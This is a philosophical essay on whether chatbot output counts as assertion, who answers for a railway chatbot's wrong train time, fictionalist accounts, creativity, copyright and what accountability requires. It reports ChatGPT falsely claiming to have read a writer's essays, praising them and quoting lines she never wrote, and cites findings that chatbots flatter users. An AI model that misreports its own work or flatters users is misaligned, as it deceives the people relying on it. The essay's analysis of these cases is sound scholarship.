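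This works well for track records, but agreement needs more caution. Bell lists training data among the features of AI systems that have no human counterpart, though he doesn't think it affects this comparison. But if several chatbots learned from the same pages, their agreement may be worth closer to the 34% in the table than to the 81%. Human experts share textbooks too, so this is a difference of degree, but it can be large enough to mislead someone who counts chatbots as she would count experts.

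Reasoning as if the chatbot were a testifier can help the traveller decide whether to believe it, but it doesn't give her anyone to hold responsible for what it said about the 22:10. Freiman agrees that we can't hold a chatbot responsible for the truth of its output, and would look to the people and institutions behind it. He notes that this runs into what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a result, it may be unclear which of them is to blame. Here, they could include the company that trained the model, the railway staff who wrote the chatbot's instructions, and whoever failed to update the timetable file. Freiman leaves the division of responsibility among such people to future work.

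## Whether a person or company speaks through the model

When a press officer announces a minister's decision and the announcement is false, reporters complain to the minister. The railway may have the same relationship with its chatbot. If so, it no longer matters much that the chatbot lacks beliefs and interests, because the railway told the traveller about the 22:10. This would be proxy assertion, with the railway as the *principal* and the chatbot as its *proxy*.

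### Bart's flour and Obama's spokesman

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied the idea to machines. His main example is software that turns map data into driving directions. Perhaps nobody has ever worked out the route from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, so the content of the directions comes from the software, not an engineer. But Nickel considers it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise, and holds that responsibility for its speech must lie with "persons or companies, or with nobody at all". He therefore divides the author's role. The machine supplies the content and wording, while the principal supplies the *force*, which makes the sentence a statement or a promise.

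Nickel compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for a bag of whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to be able to speak and adapt only well enough for this errand. As long as she does it adequately, Bart is responsible for the purchase, and anyone who wonders why she bought whole wheat flour should ask him.

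Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains how one person's words can count as another's statement. In 2017, Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis denied on his behalf that Obama had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. The denial committed Obama just as if he had made it himself, and would have even if he had been asleep. The spokesman doesn't need to believe what he says. If Richard Nixon's spokesman passed on a statement that Nixon knew to be false, the lie was Nixon's. A person or company can also deceive people through a machine. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. He counts such directions as insincere because of what the designers intended.

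Proxy assertion has three conditions:

- There is a principal who can take on the commitment.
- The principal has authorised the proxy to speak for it, and the audience knows this.
- What the proxy says is something the principal accepts, either an exact text or anything within a certain range.

Causing someone to act is different from authorising them to. In an example from *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), Brian kills Scott because someone ordered him to. The person who gave the order does not kill Scott by proxy, because nobody can authorise a crime. By the same reasoning, a company doesn't assert a sentence merely because it built or switched on the machine that produced it.

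The third condition is the hardest to apply when a proxy chooses her own words. Ludwig holds that the principal is then committed to the gist of what she says but not to details more specific than anything it had in mind. The principal may disown those details and anything that clearly contradicts its instructions, or it may endorse them afterwards. If it knows what she has said and doesn't object, people may reasonably take its silence as endorsement.

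A company can meet these conditions even if none of its staff believes the statement. Ludwig describes a chess club that will meet in the library if the library is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. Two-thirds of the members vote for each point, but every member votes against one, so nobody thinks the library meets all three requirements. The club can still sincerely announce that it does, because a group is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting on what it announces. Similarly, the railway can sincerely state when its last train leaves if it is committed to running the train at that time.

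### Four sources of the 22:10

Suppose the railway's chatbot tells the traveller 22:10 because that is the time in the railway's own timetable, which nobody has updated. The railway intended passengers to receive the times in its timetable, and the chatbot's sentence follows directly from that intention. The railway has therefore made a false statement to the traveller, even though no employee had that sentence in mind.

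Now suppose the timetable correctly gives 21:50 and the chatbot invents the 22:10. By Ludwig's rule, the railway could disown the sentence, because it contradicts what the railway gave the chatbot to convey. But the traveller sees the same words on the same web page either way, and it would be strange if her claim on the railway depended on a file she can't see. Nickel anticipates this kind of dispute with the example of a company whose automated system might sell plane tickets at yesterday's prices, leading the company to argue that the sales don't bind it because they don't reflect its intentions. He warns that principals may use their proxies to "muddy the waters" in this way.

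Ludwig's own account suggests an answer. He says that a principal can give a proxy the authority to commit it to things it never intended, as with a general power of attorney. He also requires the audience to be in on the arrangement, and passengers can know only the part of it that the railway makes public. If the railway puts its name on a chatbot and invites questions about departures, it has publicly authorised answers about departures. On this reading, the invented 22:10 is the railway's false statement, although advice from the same chatbot about heart medicine would not be. (Courts have begun to rule on such cases, on legal grounds.)

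A notice that answers may be wrong makes it harder to tell whether a company is speaking through its model. Ludwig describes a television interview in which Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a spokeswoman for Donald Trump, dismissed Obama's denial, then added that she couldn't speak for the president on whether he believed it. Viewers heard what sounded like the president's view, but he could later deny that it was his. A railway that offers train times and tells passengers not to rely on them could similarly deny that the times were its own claims.

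It is hard to find a principal for a general chatbot. This is Williams and Bayne's main objection to the proxy account, since general chatbots are what made people wonder whether machines can assert. The company runs the service, but it has no view about the last train and hasn't undertaken to form one. The problem is that nobody accepts the content of the chatbot's sentence. Nobody at the company was involved in producing it either, but that alone wouldn't matter, because a principal can speak through a spokesman even while asleep.

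Williams and Bayne discuss a case from Green and Michel in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. They allow that this case has a clearer principal, but only because the department has deployed the system to speak for it. A company that endorsed every answer of a general chatbot could be committed to conflicting answers, such as 22:10 for one user and 23:05 for the next. It may still be the principal on a few subjects. If the chatbot tells a user what its own subscription costs, the company is an obvious party to hold to that price.

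The remaining case is easier because Butlin and Viebahn claim only that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions of their own, which requires no commitment from the chatbot or the company. If the traveller pastes "The last train leaves at 22:10" into an email to her brother and sends it under her name, she is the principal and has accepted that exact sentence. Arguably no proxy is involved, since she has asserted it herself, like someone who signs a letter that a secretary drafted. The idea of a proxy fits better if she lets a program answer her messages without reading its replies. She might then have authorised it to arrange her travel but not to sell her car.

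She could also write "The chatbot says 22:10". Her brother can then hold her to the claim that the chatbot produced this time, but not to the time being correct. Carrigan, in *Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM*, reproduces a complaint about people who answer a question at work by pasting in a huge reply under the words "Claude said". Despite the title, such a person isn't literally the model's proxy, because the model has authorised nobody and has no commitment to pass on. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* suggests that recipients object because people have to treat one another's messages as assertions, so anyone who sends a message ought to make it an assertion.

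| Source of the 22:10 | Principal | Has the principal accepted this content? | Who asserts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's chatbot, reading the timetable | The railway | Yes | The railway |
| Railway's chatbot, inventing a time | The railway | Yes, if its public invitation sets the range; no, if its private instructions do | The railway, on the first reading |
| General chatbot | No clear candidate | No | Nobody, by proxy |
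| User's email | The user | Yes, by sending it | The user |

### Mouthpiece or interpreter

Williams and Bayne take a second objection from Butlin and Viebahn, and it applies even to the railway's chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script is only a conduit for the principal's assertion. Someone with the freedom to interpret the principal makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and others can sanction her if she gets this wrong. If the chatbot is a conduit, the proxy account leaves out how much more it does than a talking clock. If it is an interpreter, it needs the understanding, attitudes and interests that the account was supposed to make unnecessary.

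This is a good objection to proxy assertion as a full description of chatbots, but a weaker one against the claim that the railway has made a statement. The chatbot seems to fall between the two kinds, because it composes its sentences, unlike someone reading a script, but may have no view about what the railway believes. Nickel's division of roles allows for this, since the machine can provide the content without the force.

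Ludwig's theory seems less accommodating, because he treats being a spokesperson as a role that agents fill by exercising their agency. He also says the spokesperson's intentions fix what her words mean, so a chatbot without intentions could not fill that role. But he explains that objects can have a function because people accept that they do. A piece of wood is a rook because both players treat it as one, and a banknote is money because a community does. The railway and its passengers could likewise treat the times on the chatbot's screen as the railway's statements. The traveller would then know to complain to the railway, though the chatbot would be no more of a speaker than the departure board, which is what Williams and Bayne find unsatisfying.

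### Duties that nobody seems to owe

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Guido Löhr argues that proxies can't account for an important part of conversation. A driver who negligently causes a crash answers to the whole community, but assertions and promises create *directed* duties, which a speaker owes to a particular hearer. A clerk who tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 22:10 has a duty to the traveller, and not to an eavesdropper, to be right and to have a good reason for saying so.

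Löhr thinks we can describe a chatbot's output only with words such as "statement", "promise" and "apology", and that these words normally imply such duties. A *speech act responsibility gap* arises when a conversation with a chatbot seems to create the duties but we cannot appropriately hold anyone to them. This is worse than the problem of many hands, because there is no guilty party to identify.

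Löhr's main example is "Alexa 2.0", an imaginary household assistant that keeps learning after it is sold. He accepts the proxy account for purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But Alexa may also tell her that the sun is shining when it isn't, or agree to turn the oven on at six and then fail to do it. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon for these mistakes, because it sold her a device that needs time to learn, its engineers don't control each sentence, and a technician who inspects the device finds no fault. If the mistakes continue for months, Amazon becomes liable for a defective product. But that liability concerns the quality of the device, not the truth about today's weather, which she seemed to be owed.

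However, a company can take on a directed duty through a chatbot, since Amazon owes the chocolate to this customer and to nobody else. So the fact that the duties are directed can't be what defeats the proxy account. The weather report differs because Amazon never agreed to vouch for it. Löhr's gap therefore looks like the same problem of the missing principal, described from the hearer's side.

Amazon's excuse also depends on special features of the example. Alexa is still learning, and the imaginary manual warns the customer to expect mistakes and to keep the device for at least a year before returning it. A railway's chatbot need not learn from passengers. The railway may be unable to predict each sentence, but it can make the chatbot take departure times only from the timetable or decline to give them. If it does neither, it has chosen to accept the risk that the chatbot will invent times.

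Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to widen our concept of responsibility to include some of them. He finds the second option more attractive because he thinks the first leaves us without any language to describe what chatbots do.

Some philosophers accept the first option. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. On this view, understanding other minds means understanding what causes people to act, so models can't understand other minds and therefore can't perform speech acts. The argument depends heavily on its claim about causal relations, which many researchers would dispute. But even without this argument, the first option has fewer drawbacks than Löhr suggests. We say that a clock tells the time without supposing that it has any obligation to us, and we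 can use the terms "reading", "make-believe" and "proto-assertion" for chatbots.

The idea of a gap is also hard to sustain. Löhr himself says that if nobody can be held accountable for a chatbot's output, it seems no speech has taken place. In that case nobody has failed in a duty to the traveller, because no duty arose. She expected what a conversation with a person would have entitled her to. Her disappointment is real, but it doesn't show that anyone owed her an answer.

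### Whether a wider concept lets companies off

Löhr says little about what a chatbot's responsibility would consist of. If the traveller could hold the railway's chatbot responsible for the 22:10, she could demand an apology and the right time, but it would probably give her both even if it weren't responsible. It can't pay for her taxi, and if Butlin and Viebahn are right, it has no interests that a penalty could affect. The railway could answer her complaint by saying that the statement was the chatbot's and that the chatbot has already apologised. Nickel's ticket company had to claim, in effect, that nobody was responsible for its system's sales, whereas under the wider concept the company could blame the system.

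Löhr could reply that holding a chatbot responsible doesn't have to release anyone else. When a clerk misleads a passenger, the clerk and the railway may both have to answer for it. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law and the bots that collect web content for training AI, similarly argues that even if the law recognised bots as agents, their actions would still bind the party that deployed them. Löhr also doesn't propose to excuse companies altogether. He holds Amazon responsible for orders, defects and racist or sexist output.

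This reply works only where a company is responsible to begin with. Löhr introduced the wider concept for the sentences he thinks Amazon isn't responsible for, which he takes to be most of what Alexa produces. The chatbot would be the only party responsible for those sentences, although it has no means of compensating anyone for a loss. The worry about companies is therefore justified in the cases that are supposed to require the wider concept.

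Assigning the duty by rule seems better. Löhr accepts that a new law can bridge a responsibility gap, and Nickel expects legal and institutional norms to settle, at least in part, on whose behalf a computer speaks. A rule could make whoever deploys a chatbot the principal for its answers on any subject they invite people to ask about. The traveller would then have a claim on the railway over the 22:10 train, whether the chatbot took the time from an old timetable or generated it without a source. She would have no such claim on the company behind a general chatbot unless the company had advertised it as a source of train times.

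## Whether a model's stories and poems are creative expression

Stuck on the platform until morning, the traveller asks a general chatbot for a short story about a woman who misses her train. In the story, a stationmaster tells the woman, "The last train leaves at 22:10". The traveller was misled by the same sentence earlier, but this time she has no grounds for complaint if no such train runs.

Whether a story is presented as true is a separate question from whether it expresses anything, such as a feeling or a way of seeing the world. An elegy for an invented brother may express a great deal without having to be true, while the times on a departure board are supposed to be true but express nothing in this sense. So even if a model's story doesn't have to be true, it may not be expression in the way a novelist's story is.

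### Conversation as a game of make-believe

Mallory treats everything a chatbot produces as make-believe, including its answers about trains. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, he accepts that chatbots' words have no literal meaning, because chatbots lack the necessary intentions or do not follow conventions. (On one theory, following a convention requires the option of doing otherwise, as with driving on the left.) But people use chatbots to buy tickets and look up facts every day. Mallory finds it implausible that they are all deluded, so he tries to explain how sensible people could use text that has no literal meaning.

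He finds it in Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. For Walton, something is fictional if the participants in a game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it, as children do when they agree that the floor is lava. A *prop* is an object whose real features help to settle what the players should imagine. Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, and the real street is near Regent's Park, so it is fictional that Holmes lived near the park, even if Conan Doyle never wrote so. A prop doesn't have to be made for the game. An actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, even though it wasn't grown for that purpose. Walton also imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears. Readers who knew that nobody had written it could still find it gripping, and could laugh or cry over it.

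On Mallory's account, a chatbot's output is a prop of this kind. When "The last train leaves at 22:10" appears on the traveller's screen, she is meant to imagine that an assistant has told her the time. The assistant is a fictional character, distinct from the software as Brutus is distinct from the body of the actor who plays him.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It repeated people's statements back to them and asked questions such as "in what way?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet soon after she began typing to it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief exposure to a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory doubts this, though he concedes that Weizenbaum was there and he was not. If the secretary had believed she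 was talking to a person, he argues, she would presumably also have believed that she was among the first to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

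Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a language model is a model *of*. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate texts, as defined by its makers, rather than the world or the structure of natural languages. On this view, the train sentence is an invented example of a suitable reply, and the traveller's own imagination connects it with a train. Ruyant adds that people can turn such fictions into real communications by adopting them. Reynolds points out, and Ruyant accepts, that the conclusion holds only to the extent that developers have not trained the system on direct input from the world.

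### People who act on the answers

An obvious objection is that people act on what chatbots tell them, as the traveller did when she planned her dinner around the 22:10 train. Readers don't use train times in a novel this way.

Mallory replies that we can use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks the hearer to imagine Italy as a boot, and thereby tells her where to find a real town. He thinks pocket calculators work in the same way. A calculator doesn't know the Arabic numerals, but its user has to treat the marks on the screen as an answer to her sum. The same marks would mean something else if she were turning the calculator upside down to spell words, as schoolchildren do. We can learn arithmetic from a calculator because its marks reliably match the correct answers. People can play a similar game with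 a Ouija board, but they can't learn anything about the dead from it because its messages aren't reliable in this way.

Mallory also has to explain how people talk about what they learn. On his view, "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is literally false, because Siri has said nothing. But a listener who wants to know when the film starts can ignore the pretence that Siri spoke and keep the information about the film.

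This explains how the traveller can act on the answer without being deluded. It also means that once she uses the answer outside the game, it is no longer exempt from having to be true. Reynolds makes this point about Ruyant's version, noting that the same words can be correct in the game, false about the world and effective as a document. Whether 22:10 is a good answer for planning dinner depends on the timetable. A railway that invites passengers to use its chatbot's times outside the game can't defend a wrong one by calling the conversation a fiction.

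The theory also needs a further distinction if "fiction" is to mark text that needn't be true, as people expect. If the chatbot's answer and its short story are both make-believe, something else must explain why a wrong time is a fault in the answer but harmless in the story. Fisher's distinction between fact-seeking prompts and requests for fiction, described earlier, would explain it. A fictionalist can restate this by saying that only some games of make-believe permit players to use information from the game outside it. That seems right, but then whether the text has to be true depends on this permission rather than on the make-believe.

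Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots on the same level as calculators. Mallory holds that a better chatbot is just a more convincing prop, as the characters in modern video games are more convincing than Pac-Man without being any more real. Williams and Bayne think that a language model is closer to a human speaker in substance as well as appearance. Mallory could accept that chatbots and calculators differ greatly inside, since he allows that a network may contain representations, as a parrot's brain does, without the words it produces meaning anything. Their other objection is harder for him to answer. He compares using a chatbot to using a scientific model, and some philosophers regard all scientific models as games of make-believe. If he agrees with them, calling the chatbot a fictional speaker does much less to distinguish it from a real one.

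A fiction can also harm a person who never mistakes it for fact. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues accept that people who talk to AI companions usually know that they are pretending. One user of a "griefbot", a chatbot that imitates someone who has died, said they "just wanted to pretend it was really him". A woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo didn't believe he was real but said he had real effects on her life. Krueger and Roberts's *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (2024) also combines a fictionalist view of such relationships with attention to real feelings.

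Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* appeared in 1774, readers linked it to suicides among young men, and several recent deaths have followed conversations with chatbots. But a novelist finishes the text before anyone reads it, while a chatbot responds to each user and the two create the story together. For example, the chatbot, not the user, gave Leo two other lovers. The company can also monitor conversations after release, change the character's personality and block subjects. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm even though they can't control every sentence. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, similarly hold that fictionalism helps us understand these relationships but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns, such as emotional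 dependency and exploitation.

### Finding out what one feels

Whether a model's story expresses anything depends on what expression is. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought of it as clarifying one's own feeling. A person is troubled by something she can't yet name, and she finds out what it is by finding the words for it. Making an audience sad is different, because a person can do that without clarifying any feeling of her own.

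On this theory, a poem can't express the model's feeling unless the model has one to clarify. The evidence discussed earlier about models' internal states concerned truth and tasks, and it gives no reason to think that a model writing about a stranded passenger is upset and wants to know why. But the passenger might use the model to express her own feeling. She could ask for a poem about a night on a station platform, reject the word "lonely" because what she feels is closer to embarrassment, ask for another version and rewrite its last line. By the end she would know better what she felt, and the expression would be hers, although the model would have helped as a thesaurus does, but more actively.

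Collingwood's standard also excludes some human work. A cheerful songwriter who writes a good break-up song on commission hasn't clarified any feeling of his own, but many people will still love the song. So a machine-written poem can fail to be expression in this sense and still be worth reading.

It matters more when text appears to express a judgement that nobody has made. Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were the strongest, it replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "stunning" and praised its "unflinching emotional clarity" without having retrieved it. After she asked why it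 hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram in its response to another piece, it claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had never written.

Stone and Stojnić point out that a word like "stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own taste and implies that the speaker knows the piece. Retrieving Guinzburg's essay would have fixed only part of the problem, since the chatbot would still have had no taste of its own to express. Guinzburg wanted a reader's reaction, and the chatbot's praise falsely implied that she was getting one.

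Apologies raise a similar difficulty. The article *beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because a real one requires an agent with capacities they lack. If so, the railway chatbot's "I'm sorry" to the traveller expressed no regret.

### New combinations and familiar ones

Creativity may require less than expression does. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity by its results, as the production of new and valuable ideas. She distinguished three ways of producing them, none of which she defined in terms of feeling: combining familiar ideas, exploring the possibilities of an existing style, and transforming the style so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

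In Boden's terms, a model that writes a timetable in the form of a love letter has combined two familiar things, and one that writes a correct sonnet whose rhymes are all names of stations has explored a style. It is harder to credit a model with transforming a style, partly because the unusual rule often comes from the user's prompt. Whether a model's work meets Boden's standard also depends largely on whom the idea has to be new to. The traveller may never have read anything like the story she receives, even though thousands of other users are receiving very similar ones. But a model could surely meet some version of the standard without expressing anything.

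The way models generate text makes such repetition likely. Suppose that a model asked for a story about a missed train has only four openings, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. The probability that two separate requests produce the same opening is the sum of the squares:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

By the formula given earlier, halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to one. The openings now have probabilities of about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the chance of a match rises to 39%.

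| Temperature | Probability of the commonest opening | Chance that two stories open alike | Expected number with the commonest opening, in a class of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 39% | 16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 12 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 26% | 10 |

These figures are invented, and real stories can differ in many more ways. But they show why each pupil in a class could be pleased with her story even if her teacher has already read the same one from eleven classmates. A higher temperature helps only up to a point. With four openings, the chance of a match can't fall below 25%, and in real text a high temperature also produces more words that make no sense.

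Fine-tuning can make a model's writing even more uniform if raters reward the same qualities in every text. Stone and Stojnić note that ChatGPT's praise for Guinzburg avoided specifics and relied on generally positive words. "Clear" and "intimate" would suit almost any personal essay, which helps explain how the chatbot could apply them to one it had not seen. They also cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots reliably respond more positively to work the user is invested in.

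### Whether a poem needs a poet

The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined waves that leave a poem on a beach. They held that meaning just is what an author intends, so marks by which nobody meant anything only look like words. Walton's story in the cracks of a rock is almost the same case, yet Walton thinks it works as a full story. The philosopher Herman Cappelen, whom Mallory quotes, imagines finding a written request for a quarter on the ground and using it to ask people for money. If the writing turned out to be an accidental ink spill, he thinks it would be preposterous to say he had never asked for a quarter.

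Stone and Stojnić argue that having a meaning is a "low bar" and that text can have one without any intention behind it. Social conventions and the mechanics of producing language can give a sentence its meaning, and even people sometimes say something other than what they had in mind. If a clerk means to say 21:50 but says 22:10 by a slip of the tongue, his sentence is still about 22:10. They also observe that critics who accuse chatbots of hallucination already take the words to mean something, since text must have a meaning to misquote someone.

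This is a good reason to accept that the model's text is a story, with a heroine and a train in it. But Stone and Stojnić distinguish what a sentence means from what a system means by producing it, and expression depends on what the system means. The line "I miss my brother" in a generated poem means that the poem's speaker misses a brother, but it doesn't follow that anyone actually misses one.

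The French critic Roland Barthes argued that a text's meaning lies with its readers, not its author. Carrigan (2026) describes a slowly developing response to language models along related lines, which treats a model as a language that speaks itself without needing a writer. He quotes Maurice Blanchot, who thought that a writer belongs to a language "which no one speaks". On such a view, a widow who recognises her own loss in a generated poem has found real meaning there, regardless of the poem's origin.

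That seems true of her experience. But the theory treats the origin of every poem as irrelevant, even a person's, so we can't use it to decide whether this poem expressed anything before she read it. She might also have a good reason to care about the origin. If the poem consoles her because someone else seems to have been through the same thing, she is relying on a false belief about how it was written.

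### What readers' preferences can show

*Technologies of Literature*, written by literary critics, begins with an article on AI-generated poetry published in *Scientific Reports* on 14 November 2024. In it, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that readers could not reliably tell AI-generated poems from poems by human poets, and rated the AI-generated ones more favourably. Models have changed a good deal since then, but even a much larger preference for machine-written poems would not show that the poems express anything.

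If a widow writes a four-line poem about her husband's coat, and a model given the prompt "short poem, grief, coat" happens to produce the same four lines, readers in a blind test have no basis for rating the two poems differently. On Collingwood's theory, only the widow's poem expresses grief, because expression depends on how the words came about. An experiment that shows readers only the words therefore can't detect the difference.

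Relying on ratings can also be circular. Developers fine-tune many models to produce what raters prefer, so a high rating partly confirms that the training worked.

A blind test can refute a critic who claims that machine-written verse is always flat, or that he can hear a human life behind a real poem. If he does no better than chance at telling human poems from a model's, his sense of a human presence isn't evidence of one. Researchers could also give two groups the same poem, tell one that a widow wrote it and the other that a model did, and compare the ratings. Since nothing else would vary, any difference would show how much the readers care about a poem's origin, though not whether they are right to care.

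### Counting a writer's choices

In 2024, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that a writer chooses almost every word of a story, while someone who types a short prompt chooses very little of what comes out. If we count one choice per word, a person who gets a 3,000-word story from a 30-word prompt has made 1% of the choices. The model fills in the rest using probabilities that reflect what many other writers have done in similar places.

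The user can make more choices by asking for many versions of a story and keeping the best, but this adds less than it seems to. Picking one version from 16 takes as much information as answering four yes-or-no questions, since 2⁴ = 16. Picking one from 1,024 would amount to only ten such questions, and she would have about three million words to read. If she rewrites the story line by line, she may make several hundred decisions in an afternoon. The argument therefore allows models a place in creative work, but implies that a person's share in the result depends on how she uses them.

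Another objection is that some choices matter more than others. A photographer who presses the shutter once may make a better picture than a painter who works for a month. Choosing to tell the story of the missed train from the clerk's side could matter more than five hundred choices between "said" and "replied". A defender of Chiang could answer that someone still has to carry out that choice in sentences. If the clerk is to seem ashamed without saying so, someone must decide what he does with his hands. A person who left that to the model would then have thought of the story but not written it.

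A bolder reply is that the model makes the missing choices itself, since it selects a token several thousand times in the course of the story. In a sense it does, but a roulette wheel also lands on one number out of many. The model seems to lack a reason for taking one option over another, of the kind a writer could give when an editor asks why the clerk looks at the clock. The comparison with a roulette wheel would be unfair if researchers found that a model's internal states represented the planned ending and shaped the earlier paragraphs to prepare for it. Chiang's argument is therefore strongest against the person who typed the prompt and claims to have written the story, while whether the model can choose depends on what counts as a choice.

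### Where copyright law draws the line

A similar question about the person's share arises in copyright law. In the United States, a work must have a human author to receive copyright protection. Stephen Thaler applied to register an image and named his computer system as its author, but the Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

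Thaler had disclaimed any human author, so his case left open whether a person who uses a model as a tool can have copyright in the result. The Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. People can still have copyright in what they contribute, such as their own text where it remains recognisable in the result, a creative arrangement of generated material, or sufficiently creative changes to it.

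By this standard, the traveller has no copyright in a story she got by asking for one about a missed train. If she rewrites the ending, she may own the copyright in the new ending, but the untouched paragraphs remain unprotected. This result resembles Chiang's conclusion, although the legal test is whether the person determined the particular expression, not how many choices she made.

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view of prompting when it held that a man owned the copyright in an image he had made with Stable Diffusion. It found that he had contributed enough intellectual input by choosing and adjusting the prompts and settings. Both legal systems require a human author, but they disagree on how much that person has to do.

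In copyright law, "expression" has a narrower meaning than in Collingwood's theory and refers to the particular form of a work as opposed to the idea behind it. Copyright protects the cheerful songwriter's break-up song even though he felt nothing while writing it. It also doesn't depend on accuracy, so a false memoir may have the same protection as a true one. The law on ownership, like academic journals' separate rules on authorship, therefore doesn't establish whether a text expresses anyone's feelings or whether a reader can believe it.

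### A short story and a memoir of grief

Suppose that a model produces this paragraph:

"My brother died in March. On the night of the funeral I asked the clerk when the last train left, and he told me 22:10. I reached the platform at 22:00 and it had gone. I hated that man for a year."

A magazine could publish the text as the opening of a short story. Readers would imagine a narrator with a dead brother, and it wouldn't matter that neither of them existed. They might find the last sentence moving, or think they had read it before. But if the story named a real railway and clerk, readers might well believe that the clerk had sent a mourner to an empty platform. Fiction can include real people and places, but calling a text a short story doesn't give the writer a general licence to spread falsehoods about them.

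If the magazine published the same paragraph as a memoir, it would be telling readers that someone had lived through these events.

| Sentence | In the short story | In the memoir |
|---|---|---|
| "My brother died in March." | Readers imagine a death | The writer had a brother, and he died |
| "He told me 22:10." | The time can be any that suits the plot | A clerk told the writer this, as far as she remembers |
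| "I hated that man for a year." | It should fit the narrator | The writer really felt this |

If nobody but the model was involved, the word "I" refers to no one. There was no brother, and nobody hated the clerk. A reader who has lost her own brother and writes to thank the author has been deceived about what made her write. She has still been deceived if the prose is good. The fictionalist's point that she could have treated the text as make-believe doesn't change this either, because the magazine invited her to read it as fact. A clear notice that the narrator is invented would make the piece a short story again, provided that readers saw it before they began.

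A bereaved woman might instead give the model her notes and ask it to draft the paragraph. In such a case, as Ruyant puts it, a person appropriates a generated fiction and it becomes performative. Reynolds would add that checking is now of some use, because the text can be compared with facts about her life. She can check the month and the funeral against her notes. She may not remember whether the clerk said 22:10 or 22:15, but most readers of memoirs would forgive her for getting it wrong.

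The sentence about hating the clerk needs more care, especially if the model added it, because she can't check it against any record. She might read it and realise that she did hate him, and that hating him was easier than being angry with her brother for dying. The model's sentence would then have helped her do what Collingwood described, and she could honestly keep it. But she might also keep it only because it sounds like what a grieving person would write, and a model trained on many memoirs is good at producing such sentences. Only she can find out whether this one is true of her. If it isn't, she should take it out, even if it is the best line in the paragraph.

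## What being accountable for truth requires, and what current systems lack

When the traveller goes back to complain about the 22:10, she can find the clerk who told her about it. He remembers the conversation and can show her the column of the timetable he read. If she points to the right column, he will admit his mistake, but he wouldn't have changed a correct answer just because she raised her voice. He can warn his colleagues and put up a notice for other passengers. He could have checked before he spoke, and he doesn't want a reputation for giving passengers wrong information.

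To be accountable for truth is to be properly open to demands for reasons, correction and redress when a claim proves false. The clerk's case suggests seven conditions for this:

1. There is an identifiable bearer, which made the statement and still exists when the complaint arrives.
2. There is a record of what it said.
3. It has access to the grounds it actually relied on.
4. It corrects itself when someone shows it to be wrong, but not when someone merely presses it.
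5. Its corrections reach later conversations and the people it has already misled.
6. It controls what it says.
7. It has something to lose.

A chatbot may fail a condition for accountability because of its model or because of how a company deploys it. If the company could fix the failure without changing the model's parameters, the failure comes from the deployment.

### Which thing would answer

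"The chatbot" can refer to at least four things, and they don't all last equally long.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (the model's parameters) | They produced the words and stay the same between conversations | They hold no trace of the traveller, and may be producing "23:05" for someone else at the same moment |
| The conversation | It contains the sentence and any correction | It may be over before she reaches the platform |
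| The persona (a name and a manner) | It is what she took herself to be talking to | The company can keep the name and replace the model |
| The product | It combines the model with instructions, tools and logs | People run it, so complaints about it end up with them |

The thing that gave her the 22:10 passes the test if it still exists the next morning and someone can change it because of her complaint. The product passes, provided that the railway puts its name on it and keeps it running. The other three each lack something necessary for a complaint.

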